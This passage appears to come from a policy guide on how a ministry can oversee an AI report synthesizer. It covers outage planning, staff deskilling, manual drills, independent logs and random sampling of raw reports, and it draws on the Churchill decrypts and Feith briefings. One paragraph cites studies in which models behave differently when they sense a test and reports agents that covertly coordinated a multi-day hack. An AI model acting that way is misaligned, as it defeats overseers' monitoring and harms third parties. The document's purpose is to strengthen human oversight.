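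An AI synthesizer would probably fail in much the same way. Clinics would keep sending 1,200 reports a day, so after three days the ministry would have 3,600 unread. With new reports still arriving, a system that can process 1,500 a day would need 12 days to catch up, while one that can process 3,000 would need two. The ministry should therefore pay for spare capacity and have the system read reports from high-risk places first when it restarts.

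Partial failures are more dangerous than complete ones because the brief still arrives. If the search index stops updating, the synthesizer can still write a fluent brief from reports that are days old. Ordinary software should withhold the brief whenever fewer than, say, 95 percent of the expected reports have loaded, and tell the editor to use the backup procedure.

### What 99.5 percent availability means

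Suppliers often promise that a service will be available for a certain percentage of the time. A promise of 99.5 percent sounds reassuring, but a year has 8,760 hours:

0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours

The supplier could keep its promise and still leave the ministry without a synthesizer for 44 hours a year, possibly all at once. The promise also covers only the supplier's part of the system, while the ministry needs its network, document store, search index and model to work at the same time.

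| Arrangement | Hours without service in a year |
|---|---|
| One service with 99.5% availability | 44 |
| Four such services, all of which must work | 174 |
| Two interchangeable services that fail independently | 0.2 |
| Two interchangeable services in a data centre that fails for 20 hours a year | At least 20 |

The timing of outages matters as much as their total length. Suppose the 44 hours come as 11 four-hour outages at random times, and the synthesizer writes the brief between 5 and 7 a.m. An outage disrupts the brief if it starts between 1 and 7 a.m. A quarter of them will, so the ministry would lose about three briefs a year. If the supplier schedules its maintenance for the early morning, as many do, the number could be much higher. The contract should therefore state the hours when the ministry needs the service and the longest single outage it will accept.

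A second AI supplier is a poor backup if it depends on the same equipment as the first. The table's last row describes this weakness, which is common in backup plans. Four days before the NSA's outage, American air traffic authorities stopped all departing flights for more than four hours, and later traced the problem to a single router in Arkansas.

Cen and colleagues mapped relationships among about 9,700 organizations in the AI industry, using more than 13,000 public documents. They warn that where a few companies control something everyone needs, a local fault can spread through the whole system. Cloud companies, which rent computing power to model developers, are in that position. But the map leaves out private deals, so the ministry has to ask each supplier which data centres it uses.

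### Losing a supplier

A ministry can also lose its supplier for reasons unrelated to the quality of the service. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to relax its ban on using its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. GovExec reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated the company's products a "supply chain risk" and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out. By April the company had challenged the move in court, so agencies using its tools had to plan replacements without knowing how the case would end.

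The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, called for using several suppliers that month because he was concerned about suppliers that limit what a customer may do. He did not name Anthropic. An agency can also lose a supplier it is happy with if its own government orders it to stop using it. Having several suppliers helps in both cases.

A backup model helps in an outage only if it is ready to use. The ministry could rerun its 200 test cases on the backup every three months, which would take about 40 hours of grading a year and 80 dollars in fees. The backup will probably share many of the first model's errors, but that matters less when the alternative is no model.

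The ministry also needs to own everything it would need to switch suppliers. It should keep raw reports, past briefs, system prompts and test cases in formats that any supplier can read. Retrieval is easy to overlook. Vectors from one company's model don't work with another's, so the ministry would have to convert its whole store again. A year's reports contain about 175 million tokens, so at 10 cents per million the fee would be only about $18. But the first attempt is likely to go wrong somewhere, so the ministry should make it before a crisis.

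### Skills that fade

If every supplier fails, people have to write the brief. They may be worse at it than they were before the ministry bought the synthesizer.

The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish medical centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share of these examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

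This was not a randomized trial, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. Examinations rose from 795 in the three months before AI arrived to 1,382 in the three months after, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, less than they had found without it before it arrived. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that, though a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could. The study gives institutions good reason to measure their analysts' unaided skill, but they can't reliably predict from it how fast that skill will decline.

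Writing a brief consists almost entirely of mental tasks, and research on pilots suggests that mental skills fade more than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' ability to handle the controls was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

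New staff may never acquire the skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish school students an AI chatbot for mathematics practice. These students did 48 percent better than the others while they had the chatbot, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A new epidemiologist could likewise spend the first few months writing items by hand and use the synthesizer only to check them.

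### A day without the synthesizer

Every three months, the ministry should have its staff write a day's brief without the synthesizer. The synthesizer should still produce its own brief, hidden from the staff, so that the minister loses nothing and the auditor can compare the two afterwards. Once a year, on a quiet day, the ministry should switch the synthesizer off completely. This can reveal problems that the quarterly exercise misses, such as the list of emergency telephone numbers being stored in the synthesizer.

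In a morning, eight people reading for two and a half hours each can get through 600 of 1,200 reports, so the ministry needs to decide in advance which ones they will read. A mixture of fixed and random choices works well. The team reads all 200 reports from the places most likely to send early warnings, such as border clinics and laboratories, and a random 400 of the other 1,000.

Each report in the second group has only a 40 percent chance of being read. But if an outbreak produces five reports there, the team has a 92 percent chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.6⁵). The emergency brief will therefore catch most events that several people have reported but miss many that only one person has, and the team should state this at the top of the brief.

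The team starts at 7 a.m., reads until 9.30, writes 15 claims instead of the usual 40, and delivers them by noon. Software that doesn't use the model can add counts of deaths, free beds and drug stocks.

Before the drill, the auditor adds invented reports to the team's copy of the day's reports. Five urgent facts appear in one report each, all from places on the fixed list. Three more appear in five reports each among the other 1,000. The auditor also adds one report from a source that the inspectors have marked as suspect.

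| What the auditor checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Delivery | The minister's office has 15 claims by noon |
| Urgent facts from the fixed list | All 5 are in the brief |
| Urgent facts from elsewhere | At least 2 of 3 are in the brief |
| Sources | Raw reports support all 15 claims |
| Doubts | Every important caveat is next to its claim |
| Suspect source | The brief leaves the report out or includes the warning |
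| Independence | Nobody used the synthesizer, its search index or the supplier's login |
| Correction | Every reader hears of a false claim within two hours of its discovery |

The third pass mark allows for bad luck in the random choice of reports. A team that made no mistakes would still sometimes miss a fact, but it would find at least two of the three 98 percent of the time. For the last check, the auditor announces after the drill that one report was false and times how long the staff take to reach everyone who read a claim based on it. Thapa and colleagues also want operators to measure the time between detecting a fault and containing it.

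Each drill takes about 40 hours of the team's time and perhaps ten of the auditor's, so four drills a year take about 200 hours. The synthesizer saves that much reading time in five days. The ministry should change the team each time, because if the same eight veterans pass every drill, it won't learn how well other staff would manage after those veterans retire.

One failed drill may only mean the instructions were unclear. If the ministry fails two in a row, it should stop cutting the staff who can read raw reports, and should give the synthesizer no new subjects until a team passes.

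## Keeping channels that bypass the synthesizer

The minister, the auditor and the legislature need a way to learn what the synthesizer has left out, even if a drill shows that staff could manage for a day without it. A bypass channel carries information to a decision-maker or overseer without passing it through the synthesizer.

### When overseers read the same summary

Suppose a parliamentary committee asks how well the health ministry's synthesizer picks up reports of failed malaria treatments, and an official puts the question to the synthesizer itself. Clinics sent 50 such reports last year. The synthesizer's searches find 40 of them, 38 of which appeared in a brief, so it answers that it passed on 95 percent. The true figure is 76 percent, but the synthesizer can't count the ten reports its searches miss.

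The fault that kept ten reports out of the briefs also kept them out of the evaluation, without anyone lying to the committee. Oversight becomes circular in this way whenever inspectors, boards and legislators learn about an institution through its synthesizer, because the synthesizer then shapes the evidence they use to judge it.

Human institutions have the same problem. American law gives the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, "direct access" to any information the job requires. But the office's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, describes substantial delays in getting it. The office has no technical means of reaching most records held outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It must often request records from units close to the people under investigation, or even led by them,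 which creates opportunities for concealment.

Legislators are a step further from the information. American law requires agency heads to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", so the committees depend for information on the people they oversee. The Senate staff who investigated the Iraq estimate, for example, never saw the president's daily briefs. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2025 that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, part of which the committee oversees.

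### The possible channels

| Channel | Who uses it | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reporting | Leaders | What reports say before anyone shortens them | Someone picks the reports, or the leader misreads one |
| Direct access to the store | Inspectors and legislators' staff | Reports that never reached a brief | The office under review controls the login |
| Protected route for dissent | Staff and the people who send reports | Objections that managers dropped | People are afraid, or the complaint goes through the person it concerns |
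| Independent logs | Auditors | What arrived, what the system retrieved and who changed it | Nobody reads them |

The inspector general's difficulty shows that a legal right to information has limited use without a login. The ministry's inspector should have a read-only account that works without help from the synthesizer's operators. Managers shouldn't be able to see the inspector's searches, because the searches would reveal where an inquiry is heading. The audit committee can keep the record of those searches in case an inspector misuses the account.

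A channel for dissent has to bypass any office that the dissent might embarrass. In August 2019 an American intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but by law it had to go to Congress through the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire. Justice Department lawyers advised Maguire that it did not qualify as urgent, and he withheld it. Congress received the complaint in late September, after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide which complaints count as urgent.

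Such routes can also become crowded. The inspector general's hotline handled 1,177 new contacts in the six months to March 2026. Staff classed 318 as complaints, and seven people submitted what they considered an "urgent concern", the legal category for serious matters that may go to Congress. An institution with that many contacts may want an AI system to sort them. If that system is the synthesizer, it will help determine which complaints about its own work an inspector sees first. But the hotline received only six or seven contacts a day, few enough for people to read.

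Logs need similar separation. Ordinary software should write them, on a machine that the synthesizer can't write to, and chain the entries together:

codeₙ = H(entryₙ + codeₙ₋₁)

H is the same kind of function that computes the fingerprint of the synthesizer's settings. Each entry's code depends on the one before it, so altering Tuesday's entry changes every later code. If the auditor writes down the last code each evening, they can detect later alterations.

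The chain can't reveal entries that the software never made. The auditor can catch those by comparing the log with counts that the districts keep. If a district sent 40 reports and the log shows 38, someone has to find the other two.

Auditors should also read the log themselves or search it with simple tools, because relying on an AI summary would make the audit circular again. With 40 claims a day and 50 retrieved passages for each, the log grows by 2,000 lines a day. Software can count the lines by district and subject, and an auditor can read 20 lines chosen at random.

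### Churchill and the original decrypts

Winston Churchill demanded raw intelligence reports. In *The Grand Alliance* (1950), he wrote that he was not content with his intelligence committee's collective judgment and "preferred to see the originals myself". In September 1940 he told Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, to send him a locked box each day with every decoded message from Enigma, the German cipher machine.

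It helped him the following spring. In late March 1941 he read that Germany had ordered three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland after Yugoslavia joined its alliance, then halted the move when officers in Belgrade overthrew the Yugoslav government. Churchill concluded that Hitler meant to invade the Soviet Union, and he sent Stalin a warning in early April. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did not firmly reach that conclusion until June, days before the invasion. Churchill told this story himself after the invasion had proved him right, and people writing memoirs rarely dwell on their failed hunches.

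In early May 1941, Churchill read a decoded report by General Friedrich Paulus, who had been sent from Berlin to inspect Erwin Rommel's army in Libya. Paulus described tired troops who were short of supplies, and Churchill pressed his commander in the Middle East, Archibald Wavell, to attack soon. Wavell's offensive in June failed in three days. The report was genuine, but Churchill could not tell from it how well those troops would defend a prepared position.

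Other intercepts were authentic but wrong. History Commons, an archive service, describes a wartime file containing a late-1944 message in which Japan's naval attaché in Berlin gave Tokyo an optimistic view of Germany's military position. The message was good evidence of what the attaché believed, or wanted Tokyo to believe, but not of how the war was going. Most of the file consists of Churchill's letters to his commanders about intercepts in North Africa, Italy, Western Europe and the Pacific, and each letter gave a busy general one more thing to answer.

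Churchill also saw only a selection, because British codebreakers were soon producing far more messages than a prime minister could read, and Menzies chose some for the box. Another file that History Commons describes includes a message from a Japanese official in Berlin about the evacuation of schoolchildren from cities. Menzies also gained influence from these deliveries, so he had an interest in what Churchill thought of the contents.

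A different sort of bypass may have done more good. In October 1941 four senior codebreakers, including Alan Turing, wrote directly to Churchill because their requests for more clerks and typists had failed. One of them delivered the letter to Downing Street. Churchill ordered his staff to give them what they needed as an "extreme priority", and within a month Menzies reported that this was being done. Churchill could read the letter in a few minutes, and only someone at the top could force through the decision the codebreakers wanted.

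### The Feith briefings

Before the invasion of Iraq, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda. In 2002 he had a few staff, including two from the Pentagon policy office run by Douglas Feith, review the reporting themselves.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), the record of a February 2007 hearing, describes a paper called "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case", which an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote on 25 July 2002. A senior analyst at the agency reviewed the paper's 26 points and disagreed with more than half.

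The staff had already turned the material into a briefing for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who told them to show it to the CIA's director, George Tenet. Tenet called it useful, but later told investigators that he disagreed with it and had only wanted to end the meeting politely. On 20 August analysts from the agencies met Feith's staff and argued over the evidence. The analysts offered to record the disagreements as footnotes in a CIA paper, but Feith's staff declined because they thought a policy office should not footnote an intelligence document.

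In September the staff briefed the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff, without Tenet's knowledge and without making the changes discussed in August. The staff described a "mature symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They also listed as a "known contact" a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September 2001, although the agencies considered that meeting unverified. On one slide the staff wrote that there were "fundamental problems" with how the agencies assessed such information, and the agencies had no chance to reply.

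Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, interviewed 72 people. He found the work lawful and authorized but inappropriate, because the briefings did not clearly show where they differed from the agencies' consensus. He told senators that anyone who presents disputed, unvetted information has a responsibility to show both sides.

Feith's side had a serious answer in *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The comments point out that Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld ordered the work and that the staff marked every version as a draft. The staff had asked how the reports would look without the assumption that secular Iraqi leaders and religious extremists would never cooperate. The rebuttal says that readers did not need to be told the briefing differed from the agencies' view, because this was "inescapably obvious".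 It also notes that Tenet himself told Congress of senior-level contacts going back a decade. It objects that Gimble had no written standard for "inappropriate", and that punishing a critique would discourage the next one.

Feith, in *It was right to ask tough questions about CIA*, also stressed that Gimble had found the work lawful. Senator James Inhofe added that the questions had done some good. Some analysts had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that policymakers' questions led them to recheck the reporting and find information they had overlooked.

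Much of this defence is right. Leaders should be free to have outsiders challenge an assessment, and the agencies that disputed the al-Qaeda claims were wrong about Iraq's weapons that same autumn. But the defence justifies the questions better than it justifies the September briefing, because by then the staff knew which of their points the agencies rejected and why. A listener might well have known that the Pentagon and the CIA disagreed in general, but the label "known contact" would have led him to believe that this particular meeting was not in doubt.

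The Czech intelligence service stood by its source for the Prague meeting until 2006, so including the report was reasonable, but it should have come with the doubts about it. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that the contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda had ever become a "collaborative operational relationship".

### What separates a check from a private channel

Churchill and the White House officials both received material outside the normal assessment, so an auditor needs to look at how it reached them and what came with it.

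| What to examine | A check | A private channel for favoured claims |
|---|---|---|
| How reports get in | By lot or a fixed rule | Someone picks those that support a claim |
| What the assessors see | The same version, in time to reply | A different version, or nothing |
| Known objections | They accompany the claim | They stay behind |
| Contents over a year | Welcome and unwelcome news | Mostly welcome news |

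How people choose the reports matters a great deal because a selection can mislead even when every report in it is genuine. Suppose 30 of the ministry's reports support a claim and 90 contradict it. An aide who picks ten can hand the minister ten that all support it. If software drew ten of the 120 at random, all ten would support the claim less than once in a million draws.

Churchill's box met only some of these standards. Menzies chose the contents, but the intelligence branches of the armed services also had the decrypts, so officers who thought Churchill had misread one could argue from the same text. The September briefing fails on selection, notice and objections.

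The ministry can allow anyone to take material straight to the minister, as long as a copy goes to the synthesizer's editor and the relevant specialists the same day. The editor and specialists would have 24 hours to attach a reply of up to 100 words, but an urgent warning should not wait for the reply. Complaints about misconduct should go to the inspector instead, because sending a copy to the person accused would defeat their purpose. The inspector can keep the author's name secret.

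Feith's office identified a drawback to this rule. Staff who must show their critique to the people they criticize may soften it or not write it at all. Keeping the assessors' reply short and forbidding them to delay or edit the critique should reduce that risk, but probably won't eliminate it.

### Why AI makes independent access more important

Before the synthesizer, people at headquarters read every report, so someone could object if one disappeared. Now the drug-resistance team reads 60 of the day's 1,200 reports. Apart from the occasional audit, nobody at headquarters may ever read most of the other 1,140, and staff can't blow the whistle on the loss of a report they never saw.

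Report authors still know what they sent. The ministry could therefore send each author an automatic receipt that shows whether the morning brief cited the report, with a link for sending an objection to the inspector. The nurse at the border clinic would learn that the brief had not cited her report. If 1 percent of authors object, the inspector's staff will spend 24 minutes a day reading 12 objections. Some authors will overrate their own reports, and others will be too busy to open the receipt.

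Current research gives an institution reasons for caution about having software watch the synthesizer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes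 how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face.

These findings suggest that an institution should keep some evidence that no model has handled, because tools for monitoring the model may work less well in a few years. None of the findings shows an institutional synthesizer deceiving its users.

### What the rules require in late 2026

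American and British rules give inspectors considerable powers on paper, but they say much less about the records an AI synthesizer should leave.

The U.S. Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, but it predates language models and does not mention system prompts or retrieved passages. Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 require sourcing and statements of uncertainty in finished intelligence, which helps readers check claims but not find omissions.

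Rules on human review are weaker for intelligence agencies than for civilian ones. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires testing, monitoring and human oversight when civilian agencies use AI for decisions that seriously affect people, but it excludes national security systems. *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, an opinion article in Reason, notes that the memo presses agencies to adopt AI while potentially exempting intelligence agencies from such safeguards. The intelligence agencies' own ethics framework, from the first Trump administration, was a "living guide", not a checklist.

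A Biden administration framework of October 2024 came closer to the kind of rule needed for a synthesizer by requiring national security agencies to warn readers when intelligence analysis was based solely on AI output. The second Trump administration has moved away from earlier AI policies, so an auditor should check whether an agency still follows that rule.

Congress has concentrated on speed and security. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would ban the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from intelligence systems. Its other AI sections cover training on classified data, faster review before deployment, measures of adoption, and a security playbook. The inspector general's report says the office's work on AI led to several provisions in the final act. The report also asks for money to build secure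 systems that would make "direct access" possible in practice.

Britain's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells government bodies to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, but it is only guidance. Central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, with exemptions for national security. Public records law in both Britain and the United States sets general duties but does not list what an AI system should save.

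In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the intelligence agencies to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors the documents they ask for and access to systems. But the commissioner mainly checks whether agencies use surveillance powers lawfully, not whether their assessments are complete. The Intelligence and Security Committee has a broader remit, though ministers can withhold some information from it.

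None of these rules specifically requires an institution to keep the passages its AI retrieved or the drafts it rejected. A ministry that wants those records has to require them itself, preferably in its contract with the supplier.

### A bypass budget for the ministry

The ministry can set aside a fixed share of its reports for people to read unsummarized. Two percent of its 1,200 daily reports is 24, which one person can read in 48 minutes at two minutes each.

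Suppose the synthesizer is suppressing a theme that appears in 12 reports every day, whether through a bad ranking rule or on someone's orders. Each of those 12 has a 2 percent chance of being in the sample. The chance that the reader sees at least one is:

one day: 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215

five days: 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

The reader would thus have roughly a one-in-five chance on any given day and a 70 percent chance within five days.

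| Share read | Reports a day | Reading time a day | Chance in one day | Chance in five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 24 minutes | 11% | 45% |
| 2% | 24 | 48 minutes | 21.5% | 70% |
| 5% | 60 | 2 hours | 46% | 95% |

These are the chances of reading a relevant report, but the reader must also recognize that it matters. If the reader does so only half the time, a 2 percent sample performs like a 1 percent sample. The brief properly leaves out most reports, so about 20 of the 24 would be missing from it on a normal day. When a report looks important, the reader should search the store for others like it, using a plain word search and not the synthesizer. The reader should not wait for a second example before acting, because the chance of drawing two or more in five days is only about 34 percent.

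A random sample is poor protection against losing a single report. The nurse's warning would have a 2 percent chance of being read, so the drug-resistance team needs its own daily access to the border clinics' reports.

The ministry can improve its odds where it expects trouble by drawing half of the sample from the 200 reports that come from border clinics, laboratories and other high-risk places, and half from the remaining 1,000. If all 12 reports on a suppressed theme came from the high-risk places, the chance of drawing at least one of them in a day would rise to 52 percent, but if they all came from elsewhere, it would fall to 13 percent. This makes sense for a ministry that fears outbreaks most, though it would also help someone hide a scandal at an ordinary hospital.

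Software outside the synthesizer must draw the sample from the log of arrivals, because a report that failed to load would be missing from the search index and could never be chosen. The person who reads the sample should work for the inspector and finish reading it before opening the brief.

The minister should read three of the 24 reports. They would include the suppressed theme on only about 3 percent of days, so their main value is to show the minister what the evidence looks like before a model tidies it up. The minister may ask questions about them at once but, given Wavell's offensive, should hear from the specialists before giving an order based on any of them.

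| Weekly task | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Inspector's reader goes through 24 reports a day | 5.6 hours |
| Minister reads three of them | 0.7 hours |
| Staff search for reports similar to two suspicious ones | 2 hours |
| Inspector's staff read 12 authors' objections a day | 2.8 hours |
| Auditor checks the logs for 15 minutes a day | 1.75 hours |
| Total | About 13 hours |

Reading every report by hand would take 280 hours a week, so the whole 13-hour budget is less than 5 percent of the time the synthesizer saves. The reader will probably find nothing in most weeks, and a manager looking for savings will notice those hours. The ministry should therefore let only the audit committee cut them.
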